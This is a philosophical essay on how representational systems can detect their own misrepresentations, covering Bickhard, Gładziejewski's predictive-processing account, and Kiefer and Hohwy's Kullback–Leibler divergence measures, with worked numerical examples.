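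The best reply to the objection that the requirement is too strong is to make detectable error a condition on only one important kind of representation. Gładziejewski similarly treats his four conditions as jointly sufficient but not individually necessary. A mechanism that meets all four is similar enough to clear cases of representation, such as the use of a map, to count as representational, but one that meets fewer may still qualify. This reply means giving up Bickhard's first premise as a claim about everything that represents. It keeps the claim that a system must be able to detect misrepresentation to learn from it, which is better supported because it relies only on the premise about learning.

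### Must errors be detected, or only detectable?

Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits for a bus that usually comes at 9:05. The bus company cancelled the service the day before. At nine o'clock Alice's belief that the bus will come is already false, although nothing has yet happened to reveal the error. If an error had to be detected to exist, her belief would become false only when she noticed the bus was late.

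Bickhard requires only that errors be "at least potentially detectable", and he allows detection to be fallible and occasional. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, take the same position. If a rope makes you think of a snake, they argue, your representation is still about snakes because you could in principle recognise the mistake later. A walker who detours around the rope is wrong about it even if she never finds out.

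Every system can detect its own errors "in principle" if we may imagine any improvement to it. Even a frog could tell flies from pellets if it had a better brain. A more useful test keeps the system's abilities fixed and changes only its circumstances. The walker would discover her mistake if she went closer to the rope, but Fodor's frog would not discover its mistake even after a thousand more pellets.

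Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya apply the requirement to a neural network that classifies faces by age and labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old". The network passes the image through its layers once and produces a label, without any further assumptions about the face that could turn out to be false. They therefore conclude that the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, although its users would say it had.

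A harder case is a person who always takes shrews for mice, even at close range. We can apply the requirement to her representation MOUSE as a whole, without demanding that she be able to detect every error she makes with it. She might discover, for instance, that she had taken a ball of wool for a mouse. This shows that she can detect some mistakes with MOUSE, but not that taking a shrew for a mouse is one of them. For Buckner, that depends on whether she could learn to exclude shrews if she had good evidence of her mistake. If no evidence would ever improve her use of MOUSE, he would not say that it stood for mice alone. Philosophers who think that people cannot correct some of their errors will see this as a weakness of his theory.

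### Does detection determine content or only give evidence of it?

Bielecka and Miłkowski read Fodor as treating the ability to recover from a mistake as evidence of what a creature represents. In their own view, error detection provides such evidence and also helps determine content.

A good reason to prefer the evidential view is that someone can lose the ability to discover an error without, it seems, any change in what their experience is about. Suppose Macbeth's hand goes numb and he loses every other means of checking what he sees. He can no longer find out whether there is a dagger in front of him, but it still looks to him as if there is one.

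The evidential view also exposes a gap in Bickhard's argument against Fodor, Dretske and Millikan. Bickhard shows that a person can't consult the facts that give the concept COW its meaning, but it doesn't follow that she can't detect an error in using it. Suppose evolutionary or learning history determines that COW means cow. If she applies COW to a horse, she can still discover her mistake by walking up to the animal and hearing it neigh. She doesn't need to know any of that history, just as she can discover that a banknote is forged without knowing how the law makes genuine notes valuable.

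Buckner has the best reply on behalf of the stronger view. His definition concerns what error correction would do when working properly, so a numb hand or a passing failure of attention leaves content unchanged. Correction also helps determine content when an animal's past learning fits several contents equally well, for example by settling whether a representation means "duck" or "duck or decoy". This doesn't show that correction determines content in every case, and Buckner's lower tiers imply that it doesn't.

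Gładziejewski separates the question of what makes something function as a representation from the question of what it represents, and his error-detection condition is part of his answer to the first. On this view, a rat's map could get its content from the resemblance the rat exploits, and error detection would explain how the rat can treat the map as something that may need changing.

### Does checking start a regress?

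The person who hears the horse neigh is checking what she sees against what she hears, and she can also mishear. If she had to check every representation against another before using it to detect an error, she would never finish.

Bickhard ends the regress with something that isn't a representation. The frog either enters the expected internal state or doesn't, and this can change its behaviour without anything in the frog representing the result. Buckner ends it with simpler representations. The person looking at the decoy checks for quacking and feathers, which evolution or basic learning has already equipped her to represent. But the simplest of these contents don't depend on error correction, so Buckner has to allow some representation without it, which Bickhard's first premise rules out.

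Bielecka and Miłkowski offer another solution, which appeals to inconsistency. If one indicator shows the engine running at 900 revolutions a minute and another shows 1,200, at least one is wrong. The controller can detect the conflict without a third indicator, although it needs more information to determine which reading to correct.

Comparing two indicators reveals more errors when the indicators fail independently. Suppose each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, then when the first is wrong there is a 90 per cent chance that the second is right, and the disagreement will reveal the error. But if the same slipping belt drives both indicators, they will go wrong together and agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

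Bielecka (2019), in *I Err, Therefore I Think*, defends a general account of error detection based on coherence, or how well a system's representations fit together. In a commentary on the book, Gładziejewski (2020), in *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?*, considers cases from perception, movement, memory and cognitive dissonance in which making representations more coherent seems to systematically produce false ones. For example, someone might resolve a conflict between two beliefs by giving up the true one. Gładziejewski argues that these cases are not genuine counterexamples, and that coherence is a guide to truth when other things are equal. Other things are not equal when the sources share a fault, as two indicators on one belt do.

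## How does prediction error reveal misrepresentation, on Gładziejewski's account?

Gładziejewski argues that prediction error, the mismatch between predicted and actual input, lets the brain detect its own misrepresentations. A controller with two speed indicators can detect an error when their readings conflict. If predictive processing is right, a brain can make a similar comparison with a single stream of input, because it also predicts that input.

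This argument is part of Gładziejewski's answer to the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained that cognitive scientists apply the word "representation" to almost any internal state that links a stimulus to a response. Ramsey asked them to show that such states do the job of representing. Gładziejewski replies that generative models do the same job as maps because, like maps, they resemble what they represent, guide action, can do so without contact with the thing represented, and let their users detect errors.

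He relies on all four properties together to exclude things that have some of them but represent nothing. A key, for example, opens a lock only if its shape matches the lock, so it depends on a structural resemblance, but nobody thinks it represents the lock. Some structures also guide action without contact with the object, yet don't represent anything in a useful sense. Because he doesn't treat any one property as necessary, his account is less vulnerable than some to the argument in *Error detection is not necessary for representation* that requiring error detection would exclude representations proposed to explain visual illusions.

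### What counts as an error

On Gładziejewski's definition, a system misrepresents when two conditions hold. First, perceptual inference has selected a hypothesis whose place in the model doesn't correspond to the actual cause's place in the world's causal structure. Second, as a result, the actions that the hypothesis guides don't reduce prediction error effectively "on average and in the long run", given the type of circumstances the system is in.

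A hypothesis's place in the model consists of its relations to the model's other parts. The tiger hypothesis has a certain prior, makes roars and sharp teeth probable, and is connected to what tigers do when people touch them. The toy hypothesis has a different prior and predicts something soft that stays where it is. When a person mistakes a tiger for a toy, her brain has selected a hypothesis whose place in the model is wrong, because the tiger's actual causes and effects match the relations of the tiger hypothesis.

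The second condition concerns what happens when she acts. She may try to hug the supposed toy, expecting soft fabric and no movement, and this will probably produce a large prediction error. The words "as a result" exclude failures unrelated to the hypothesis. For example, the rat with an accurate map and a bad leg has not misrepresented the maze, because its failure comes from the leg.

In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Facchin accepts that generative models allow error detection. Someone who drinks what she takes to be coffee predicts its taste, and if the taste is different, the prediction error leads her to revise the hypothesis that it is coffee. But he rejects the argument that these models resemble the world in the required way. Gładziejewski compares the world with a network of variables and links, which is a mathematical object, but a representational vehicle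 has to be physical. This objection also affects Gładziejewski's definition of error. If nothing in the brain had the right structure, there would still be prediction errors, but no hypothesis would have a place in a structure that could fail to correspond to anything.

The definition draws on Hohwy's 2013 book *The Predictive Mind*. Kiefer explains in *Chapter 8* that Hohwy treats misperception as inference that reduces prediction error in the short term but undermines its reduction in the long term. Suppose someone sees a dog in a field at night and takes it for a sheep. Her brain selects the sheep hypothesis because it best fits the dim shape at that moment. But the hypothesis can lead to other false beliefs, such as about where the sheep are, which produce prediction errors later. Hohwy uses this difference between short-term and long-term effects to answer the disjunction problem. The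 person has misperceived a dog, rather than correctly perceived a "sheep or dog at night", because representing the animal as a dog would have reduced prediction error more in the long run.

Gładziejewski adds that misrepresentation probably comes in degrees, in proportion to the prediction error a hypothesis produces. Mistaking a tiger for a lion should lead to fewer surprises than mistaking it for a toy, since lions also roar and bite. These degrees seem to measure how badly a hypothesis misleads the system, not how close it is to being true.

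If every prediction error were a degree of misrepresentation, all perception would misrepresent to some extent, because the brain never predicts its input perfectly. Hohwy is willing to accept this, but Kiefer suggests that some prediction errors only resolve uncertainty. A person who opens a box without knowing what is inside receives input she didn't predict, but she wasn't wrong about the contents.

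Even this distinction is hard to draw in a Bayesian system. If the brain gives four possibilities a probability of 25 per cent each and then raises one to 75 per cent, it has to lower the other three, which looks like correcting an earlier view. Gładziejewski's definition doesn't depend on how we draw the distinction, because a correct hypothesis can guide action effectively without reducing prediction error to zero.

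### From hypothesis to revision

A brain can't compare its model with the world from the outside, so Gładziejewski follows Bickhard in locating signs of error in the results of its actions.

When a person mistakes a tiger for a plush toy, her brain uses the toy hypothesis to predict what she will feel and see if she touches it. When she reaches out, her brain compares the actual sensory input with this prediction and weights the difference by the estimated precision of the signal. If the weighted error passes a threshold, the brain restarts perceptual inference to look for a hypothesis that fits better. The brain never has to compare the toy hypothesis with the tiger itself.

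A large prediction error is evidence that something earlier in the process was inaccurate, because a more accurate model tends to produce more accurate hypotheses, and actions based on accurate hypotheses tend to have the predicted results. Similarly, a traveller can judge a map by how often it leads her into obstacles.

In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski describes two mechanisms by which a system could detect its own misrepresentation, using a more sophisticated version of the toy car that steers by a groove. Before driving on the real track, the car sends a miniature version of itself around a miniature track to choose the best internal map. In one design, sensors register each time the car hits the side of the real track, and after a certain number of bumps a detector stops the car and restarts the simulation to choose another map. In the other,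 sensors measure the car's distance from the sides, and the car stops if these readings differ too much from those in the simulation.

Predictive processing gives the brain a mechanism of the second kind. This design has the advantage of letting the car detect a discrepancy before it hits anything, just as a person can discover that a tiger isn't a toy without hugging it. Even an eye movement can test a hypothesis. In both designs, the part that detects the error only has to react reliably to it. Gładziejewski points out that this part doesn't need to represent that the map is wrong, so his account doesn't explain representation by assuming more of it.

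### A tiger in good light and in fog

Some invented figures show how precision affects detection. Suppose the person claps her hands and watches how far the thing moves. The toy hypothesis predicts a movement of 0 metres and the tiger hypothesis predicts 4 metres. She observes a movement of 3.5 metres. A common way to calculate the weighted error is:

weighted error = precision × (observed − predicted)²

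If the precision is 1 in good light, the toy hypothesis has an error of 1 × 3.5² = 12.25 and the tiger hypothesis an error of 1 × 0.5² = 0.25. If the precision is 0.04 in fog, both errors are divided by 25.

| Hypothesis | Predicted movement | Weighted error in good light | Weighted error in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plush toy | 0 | 12.25 | 0.49 |
| Tiger | 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Suppose the brain revises its hypothesis when the weighted error exceeds 1. In good light, the toy hypothesis produces an error above 1, so perceptual inference begins again and the tiger hypothesis replaces it. In fog, the error is only 0.49, so she continues to see a toy. The tiger hypothesis would still fit better, but nothing prompts the brain to look for an alternative.

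Her mistake in the fog doesn't necessarily mean that her brain has malfunctioned, because a perfect reasoner would make it too. A precision of 0.04 is a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 metres, so a motionless toy could easily appear to move by 3.5 metres. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the observation is about 400 times as probable under the tiger hypothesis as under the toy hypothesis in good light, but only about 1.3 times in fog. In the toy shop, where the prior probability of a tiger was 1 per cent, the observation would raise it, by Bayes' rule, to about 80 per cent in good light but only to about 1.3 per cent in fog.

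The brain can also misjudge the precision, however. If it still uses a precision of 0.04 after the fog has cleared, it will miss an error that the evidence clearly reveals. If it uses a precision of 1 in thick fog, it will treat noise as evidence. About 84 per cent of its observations of a real, motionless toy in that fog will be off by more than 1 metre, and each of these will lead it to question a correct hypothesis.

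Error detection also depends on the threshold. Even in good light and with the right precision, a real toy would produce a prediction error above a threshold of 1 about 32 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 4 would reduce this to about 5 per cent, and the brain would still detect its mistake about the tiger. But a higher threshold makes errors in fog even harder to detect.

The person can improve her chances by moving closer or watching for longer. If she averages 25 observations in the fog and their errors are independent, the average has a precision of 25 × 0.04 = 1. An average movement of 3.5 metres would then give the toy hypothesis a weighted error of 12.25, the same as a single observation in good light. She may therefore still be able to detect an error that she misses at first.

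### Is the model wrong, or only the hypothesis?

A system can have a faulty model or misapply an accurate one, just as a driver can have a bad map or be wrong about her position on a good one. Gładziejewski adds that a faulty model may have the wrong priors, the wrong likelihoods or the wrong account of how things affect each other over time, and that a system may misapply an accurate model because the sensory signal is poor.

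A mistake about the current situation can produce the same prediction error as a mistake in the model itself. For example, one person knows how tigers differ from toys but mistakes this tiger for a toy after a brief glimpse. Another person's model treats every large striped thing as soft and motionless. Both clap, predict that the tiger won't move, and see it move 3.5 metres. In good light each has a weighted error of 12.25, which doesn't show which fault caused it. Similarly, a walker in Brooklyn won't find the turning she expects if she thinks she is in Upper Manhattan, or if she knows where she is but has an outdated map.

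Gładziejewski proposes that the system's response to the error amounts to a diagnosis, so the system doesn't need to make a separate judgement about what went wrong. If it changes its current hypothesis without changing the model, it treats the failure as a misapplication of the model. If it adjusts the model's parameters or simplifies the model, it treats the model as faulty.

The diagnosis can be mistaken, and the current error won't always reveal this. The first person's brain should switch to the tiger hypothesis, which leaves an error of 0.25. But it could instead change its model so that plush toys move by 3.5 metres when someone claps. This would leave no error, so the wrong diagnosis fits the observation better than the right one. The changed model leads to errors only later, when ordinary toys stay still and each one produces an error of 12.25.

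The brain sometimes has better evidence that the model is at fault. Suppose the second person's only alternative to a toy is a cardboard cut-out, with a predicted movement of 1 metre. Switching to that hypothesis would reduce the error only to 6.25. If every available hypothesis leaves a large error, and this keeps happening in good light, the brain has a reason to change the model. This evidence comes from a pattern of failures, and Gładziejewski's point is that a single failed action can't provide it. He says what the two diagnoses consist in, but he doesn't explain how a brain would arrive at the right one.

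Each fault can also lead to the other. Kiefer points out that mistaking a dog for a sheep at dusk slightly changes the perceiver's priors for similar scenes. This makes the same mistake a little more likely in future, so misapplying a good model can make the model worse. Gładziejewski likewise allows that a misrepresentation may damage later perceptual inference if the system doesn't correct it quickly.

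### Prediction error as a fallible sign

Gładziejewski concedes that prediction error is a fallible sign of misrepresentation, because the brain can calculate it wrongly. Suppose a person correctly perceives an object as a toy, predicts that it won't move and observes no movement. If a fault in the comparison produces a large error signal anyway, her brain may abandon a true hypothesis. A fault that makes the signal too small could hide a real mistake.

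Errors also arise when a prediction works as a goal. Someone who correctly recognises a tiger may predict that she will be somewhere safe, and then run until she is. Gładziejewski compares this prediction to a cross that marks a destination on a map, and an ordinary perceptual hypothesis to a cross that marks the traveller's present position. The prediction of safety is false when she starts running, but it isn't a misrepresentation on his definition, which covers only hypotheses selected through perceptual inference. The brain should respond to this error by continuing to act. Deciding instead that the tiger was a toy would be disastrous. The brain can't tell from the size of the error which response is right, so it must also keep track of which predictions are goals.

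Prediction error can still meet the requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors, since Bickhard also allows detection to be fallible. Critics separately question whether the error signal is about the world at all.

### Can a single error go undetected?

Suppose the tiger doesn't move when the person claps. The toy hypothesis predicted this exactly, so its error is zero, while the tiger hypothesis has a weighted error of 16 in good light. She walks home and never learns that she was near a tiger. Her hypothesis was false, but it predicted the input better than the true one would have.

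The phrase "on average and in the long run" is meant to allow for such cases. Gładziejewski notes, following Hohwy, that a false hypothesis can sometimes reduce prediction error well, but that this becomes less likely over more interactions. If the tiger stays still after 3 claps out of 10 and moves 4 metres after the other 7, the toy hypothesis has an average error of 11.2 and the tiger hypothesis 4.8. The true hypothesis does better overall, although it does worse on the three claps after which the tiger stays still.

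But this person clapped only once. Kiefer raised the same worry about Hohwy's account, that a single misperception may never lead to prediction error. Hohwy mentions a starker case, in which the person dies immediately after the misperception. If the long run means what actually happens later, neither person misrepresented anything. We would also need to know the rest of someone's life to say whether she was wrong now.

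In his reply to Kiefer, Hohwy finds this slightly uncomfortable and is tempted to say that a misrepresentation is an inference that would, or might, impair the reduction of prediction error. Gładziejewski's wording supports a similar reading, since he says attempts to hug the tiger "would produce large error on average". On this reading, the person who walked home did misrepresent the tiger, because actions based on the toy hypothesis tend to go badly in circumstances like hers. Gładziejewski's definition therefore allows for a single undetected error. Kiefer and Hohwy later built on his account, but they measure misrepresentation by comparing probability distributions.

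On this reading, a lot depends on what we count as circumstances like hers. If the type is "facing a tiger", the toy hypothesis leads to large errors on average. If it is "facing a sleeping tiger from behind thick glass", the same hypothesis may work well every time. This resembles Cummins's objection that any causal route becomes reliable if we describe its circumstances in enough detail. The broader type seems more natural, but Gładziejewski's definition leaves open how broad the type should be.

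Some false hypotheses may work well in all the circumstances a system usually meets. Dolega's *Moderate Predictive Processing* considers a model that wrongly assigns a common cause to two things that regularly occur together. The model may keep predicting well until something unexpected separates them. Its hypotheses meet the first condition for misrepresentation, because they don't correspond to the actual causes, but not the second, because they reduce prediction error effectively in the system's normal conditions.

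Gładziejewski could avoid this result by defining misrepresentation with the first condition alone and using the second to explain how systems usually discover it. This seems better, because it lets a hypothesis be false even if its falsehood never harms the system. Success in action could still help to determine what the model represents. In Gładziejewski's car example, the groove's content is the track on which it would guide the car successfully. Once success across many uses has determined what a model's parts stand for, one of its hypotheses can be false without making any particular action fail.

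## How do Kiefer and Hohwy measure misrepresentation as a distance between distributions?

Someone who hears a dog bark at dusk might think the dog is probably out on a walk but give some weight to its being in its pen. Gładziejewski's definition applies to a hypothesis that perceptual inference has selected, so it doesn't directly measure how wrong she is when she spreads her confidence over several. In a *Synthese* article, Kiefer and Hohwy measure misrepresentation by comparing probability distributions. Their internal measure compares the system's current estimate with what its own model implies, and their external measure compares the model with the world. They describe the internal measure as subjectively accessible, which would let the system use it to detect its own errors.

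### Content from a role in the whole model

Before we can say that some probabilities are wrong, we need to know what they are probabilities of. Hohwy's 2013 book drew on theories that say a state represents, roughly, whatever it carries the most information about on average. Kiefer objected that every step between a dog and the brain adds noise to the signal, so a brain state normally carries more information about activity in the eyes or ears than about the dog. He suggested that a model's current structure determines what its states represent, and that causes outside the head explain how the model acquired that structure.

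Kiefer and Hohwy develop this suggestion into a theory on which a state's content depends on its role in the whole generative model. A hypothesis is about dogs, for example, because it makes a bark probable, becomes more or less probable depending on whether the scene is a town or a farm, and competes with the sheep hypothesis to explain a shape in a field.

Philosophers have long defended similar theories, in which a thought's content depends on the inferences it is part of. The relevant inferences, such as "It's raining, so the street is wet", depend on how the world works and not only on logic. A model that makes many such inferences correctly will mirror the world's regularities. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore see no conflict between explaining content by role and explaining it by resemblance.

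Their theory is holistic, meaning that the content of each part of the model depends on the other parts. A dot on a map stands for a town because of its position among the other dots, not because it resembles the town, and only the map as a whole resembles the country. Similarly, the dog hypothesis represents a dog because of its place in the model, without itself resembling a dog.

Holism makes it hard to say that someone has changed her mind about the same thing. If a listener learns that dogs are afraid of thunder, one relation in her model changes, and strictly speaking the content of all her hypotheses changes too. Kiefer and Hohwy can reply that the old and new contents are nearly the same, because they treat structural resemblance as a matter of degree.

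For Kiefer and Hohwy, the model as a whole stands for a possible world. Hinton (2005) gives an example in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* He trained a network on images of handwritten digits and their labels. When he fixed the label, say to "2", and let the network run without showing it an image, it generated images that looked like handwritten 2s. Hinton describes a mental state as the state of a hypothetical world in which the network's internal representation would be an accurate perception.

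### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Kiefer and Hohwy give the example of a dog that may be on a walk or in its pen. Suppose a listener hears a bark. This input is e, and h is a hypothesis about where the dog is. The figures used with this example are invented.

| | On a walk | In the pen |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the bark | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.05 | 0.20 |
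| Model's exact posterior, p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Listener's current estimate, q | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The two products add up to p(e) = 0.25, her model's overall probability of the bark, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior. But her brain has used a quick approximation, written q(h) by Kiefer and Hohwy, that favours the wrong hypothesis by her model's own standards.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of one distribution, a, from another, b, is:

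KL(a||b) = Σ a(h) log [a(h) / b(h)]

For each hypothesis, we take the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, multiply by its probability under a, and add the results. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For the listener:

KL(q||p) = 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) = 0.877 − 0.294 = 0.583 nats

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. Here, KL(p||q) is 0.534 because it reverses the signs of the log ratios and weights them by p instead of q.

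For this reason the divergence is a distance only in a loose sense. *Introducing Variational Inference in Statistics and Data Science Curriculum* (2023) points out that it also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Suppose an estimate gives two hypotheses 0.5 each, the model's posterior gives them 0.25 and 0.75, and the actual frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9. The estimate diverges from the posterior by 0.144 nats and the posterior from the frequencies by 0.092, but the estimate diverges from the frequencies by 0.511. An estimate can therefore diverge from the world by much more than the sum of the two smaller divergences.

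### How a system can approach a posterior it can't compute

The listener's exact posterior took only a few lines of arithmetic because there were just two hypotheses to sum over. Realistic models have far too many. In *Variational Inference*, Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) consider a model that sorts observations into clusters. With two clusters and 100 observations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible assignments, and computing p(e) exactly means adding up a term for each. Variational inference avoids this sum by searching a family of simpler distributions for the member, q, that is closest to the posterior in KL divergence.

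It may seem that we would need to know the posterior to find the distribution closest to it. A short derivation shows why we don't. Start from the definition:

KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h|e)]

The posterior p(h|e) equals p(e, h)/p(e), where p(e, h) is the prior times the likelihood. Substituting this gives:

KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(e, h)] + log p(e)

Here log p(e) stands outside the sum because it is the same for every hypothesis and the values of q(h) add up to 1. Now define L as Σ q(h) log [p(e, h) / q(h)], which is the remaining sum with its sign reversed. Moving it to the left gives:

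KL(q(h)||p(h|e)) + L = log p(e)

The listener's L is 0.7 × log(0.05/0.7) + 0.3 × log(0.20/0.3) = −1.969. Adding the divergence of 0.583 gives −1.386, which is log p(e), the logarithm of 0.25. Since the divergence is never negative, L can't be greater than log p(e), which is why statisticians call L the evidence lower bound.

Because log p(e) is fixed for a given model and input, any change to q that raises L lowers the divergence by the same amount. If the listener changes her estimate from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, L rises by 0.478, from −1.969 to −1.491, and the divergence falls by 0.478, from 0.583 to 0.105. Calculating L requires only q and the products of priors and likelihoods, so a system can improve its estimate without working out the posterior. Kiefer and Hohwy regard reducing prediction error as one way a brain could do this, assuming the distributions involved are normal.

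Hinton interprets the identity in terms of messages. A sender wants to tell a receiver which sound occurred, and both have the same model. The sender names a hypothesis and then describes the sound given that hypothesis, using short codes for whatever the model makes probable. If the sender chooses hypotheses according to q, the message has an average length of 2.580 nats. The random choice of hypothesis can carry 0.611 nats of some other message, so the net length is 1.969 nats, which is minus L. If the sender used the exact posterior instead, the net length would be 1.386 nats. The divergence of 0.583 nats is the extra length that results from using q rather than the exact posterior.

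### Three candidate measures

An older proposal compared only inputs. Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, describe a network in which the environment sets the states of some "visible" units and the network sets the states of the rest. When the network runs freely, with no input from the environment, its visible units still pass through various patterns. Hinton and Sejnowski measure the discrepancy between model and environment as:

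G = Σ P(V) log [P(V) / P′(V)]

P(V) is the probability of a pattern V when the environment sets the visible units, and P′(V) is its probability when the network runs freely. The distance between the two distributions is a KL divergence, which is zero when the network produces every pattern as often as the environment does. The network can reduce it with a simple rule that adjusts each connection based on how often the two units it links are on together in each condition.

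Kiefer and Hohwy reject G as a measure of misrepresentation because it leaves out the model's account of what causes the inputs, and models that posit different causes could produce the same inputs. If barks really occurred on a quarter of occasions, as the listener's model predicts, G for "bark or no bark" would be zero however wrong she was about where the dog is when it barks. They think such a coincidence is very unlikely in practice, but still regard accuracy about inputs as at best a proxy for accuracy about the world.

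Kiefer and Hohwy instead propose KL(q(h)||p(h|e)), the divergence between the system's current estimate and its own model's posterior. For the listener, this internal measure is 0.583. Both distributions are over hypotheses about causes, and the posterior depends on how the model relates those causes to each other and to the input.

The comparison assumes that q and p are about the same things, which is less obvious if holism is true. On a common view of the brain, connections running upwards from the senses compute q, and connections running downwards implement the generative model. If different structures have different contents, q and p might be about different worlds. Kiefer and Hohwy reply that the upward connections learn to reverse the downward ones, so in a well-trained system the two share a structure, as a person and her mirror image do. This reply is less convincing early in learning,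 when the two sets of connections may share little structure and the divergence between q and p is likely to be large.

The internal measure shows at best whether the estimate misrepresents the world as the model describes it. For accuracy about the actual world, Kiefer and Hohwy introduce c, the distribution that real causes follow. Their external measure is KL(p(h|e)||c(h)), the divergence between the model's posterior and the actual probabilities. Suppose that the owner has started walking the dog at this hour, on a path behind the pen, so that the dog is on a walk on 90 per cent of the occasions when the listener hears such a bark. Then c is 0.9 and 0.1, and the external measure is:

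KL(p||c) = 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) = 1.363 nats

### Better inference can make an estimate worse

The listener's estimate of 0.7 and 0.3 was a poor approximation to her model's posterior, but it was close to the actual frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1. As she corrects the estimate to match the posterior, it moves away from those frequencies.

| Estimate (walk, pen) | Internal measure | L | Estimate's divergence from c |
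|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.583 | −1.969 | 0.154 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.105 | −1.491 | 0.751 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | −1.386 | 1.363 |

When the internal measure reaches zero, her estimate equals the model's posterior, so it diverges from the world as much as the model does. Before that, errors in her inference had been compensating for errors in the model.

Kiefer and Hohwy accept that accuracy relative to the model is only as valuable as the model. They expect the internal measure to track the external one over time, because learning from sensory input improves the model too. If the listener's likelihoods are right and experience raises her prior for a walk at this hour from 0.5 to about 0.97, exact inference gives her the right answer, a posterior of 0.9 and 0.1, and the external measure falls to zero.

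This expectation seems reasonable for a system that keeps learning in a fairly stable environment. But the internal measure can't produce the improvement by itself. It is already zero in the last row of the table, where the listener is furthest from the truth, so it gives her no reason to change anything. If anything inside her indicates a fault in her model, it is log p(e). A model needs changing if it repeatedly gives low probability to the inputs that arrive and another model would have given them higher probability. But log p(e) measures how well the model predicts inputs, which Kiefer and Hohwy thought was too indirect a measure of misrepresentation.

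### Can the system access the internal measure?

Kiefer and Hohwy claim that the internal measure, unlike the external one, is accessible from the "animal's perspective" and can therefore guide learning. But statisticians who use variational inference can't compute the corresponding divergence for their own approximations. As Blei and colleagues explain, it depends on log p(e), the quantity that was too hard to compute in the first place. A system that could compute log p(e) could also compute the exact posterior and would not need an approximation.

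The system can compute L, which equals log p(e) minus the divergence, so a low value may mean either that the estimate is bad or that the input is improbable according to the model. Suppose the listener's model had given the bark a likelihood of 0.195 if the dog is on a walk and 0.084 if it is in the pen. Her estimate of 0.7 and 0.3 would then be almost exactly right, but L would still be about −1.97 because the model now finds the bark less probable overall. She couldn't tell from L alone whether she was badly wrong about a fairly common sound or right about a rarer one.

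*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) concludes for this reason that the bound is "next to useless" for judging how good an approximation is. *PAVI* (2023) agrees that L can rank approximations to the same posterior but gives no absolute measure of their quality, so it also compares its approximations with solutions obtained by other means. According to *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026), the unknown gap may be substantial when q has to come from a restricted family such as the normal distributions, the family that Kiefer and Hohwy assume when they connect variational inference to prediction error.

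Changes in L are also ambiguous when the model itself is learning because, as Hinton notes, L can rise while log p(e) falls. Suppose the listener keeps her estimate of 0.7 and 0.3 but changes her likelihoods from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.15. L rises from −1.969 to −1.494, and the internal measure drops almost to zero because she has adjusted her model to agree with her estimate. But the probability her model gives to the bark falls from 0.25 to 0.225.

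A system can sometimes detect that its estimate is wrong without knowing p(e). If q were the exact posterior, dividing prior × likelihood by q(h) would give the same number, p(e), for every hypothesis. The listener gets 0.05/0.7 = 0.07 for the walk and 0.20/0.3 = 0.67 for the pen, so her estimate is wrong. *Yes, but Did It Work?* uses a diagnostic based on these ratios, calculated for a sample of possibilities drawn from q. An estimate can pass this check even if it gives far too little probability to an important possibility, because the sample will rarely include that possibility.

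The claim of accessibility is therefore partly right. With the model held fixed, a system can tell whether a revision has reduced its internal measure, and by how much, which is enough to guide perceptual inference. But it usually can't tell how large the remaining divergence is. Bickhard's criterion requires only that the system register an error and use it, so even this limited access may be enough, although the error is a departure from the system's own model.

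### What lets c range over the model's own variables?

KL divergence compares two distributions over the same set of possibilities. It can compare q with p because both assign probabilities to the model's hypotheses. But c belongs to the world, and the variable h exists only in the listener's brain, where the two hypotheses may be no more than two patterns of activity. To say that one of these patterns has a probability of 0.9 under c, we must already have paired it with the dog's being on a walk.

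The external measure depends heavily on the pairing. If the pattern we had been calling "walk" stood for the pen, and the other pattern for the walk, c would be 0.1 and 0.9. The measure would fall from 1.363 to 0.044, and a seriously mistaken model would count as a good one. The dots on the map raised the same difficulty.

Kiefer and Hohwy's theory of content has to supply the pairing. They provisionally require a homomorphism between the model's network of causes and the world's before any degree of similarity counts, and a homomorphism pairs the parts of one with parts of the other. When more than one pairing is possible, each hypothesis's role in the rest of the model can help decide between them. The listener's "walk" hypothesis also predicts an empty pen and a missing lead. If we swapped the labels, those predictions would be badly wrong, so they support pairing the hypothesis with walks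 even though its probability after this bark is inaccurate.

That answer works only if most of the model is accurate, and the best-fitting pairing isn't always the right one. Here, the listener's use of the model can determine which pairing is right. If she goes to the gate to meet the dog when one hypothesis is probable and to the pen when the other is, her success depends on pairing the first with the walk and the second with the pen. Kiefer and Hohwy require a system to exploit the resemblance, but this condition is part of their theory of content, and the divergence formula can be applied only once the pairing is fixed.

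*What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* distinguishes the mathematical contents of the states that predictive processing describes from their cognitive contents. For example, a state might have a probability of 0.2 as its mathematical content and the dog's being on a walk as its cognitive content. We can calculate the internal measure from the mathematical contents alone, but we also need the cognitive contents to calculate the external measure.

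Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018) raise a related objection in *Enactivism and predictive processing*. They argue that KL divergence measures information, that it is equivalent to covariance given some further steps, and that covariance doesn't establish what anything represents. They are right that the divergence can't provide content, since we can calculate it for two loaded dice that represent nothing. Kiefer and Hohwy can reply that the model's structure and use provide the content, and that the divergence measures error only in states that already have content.

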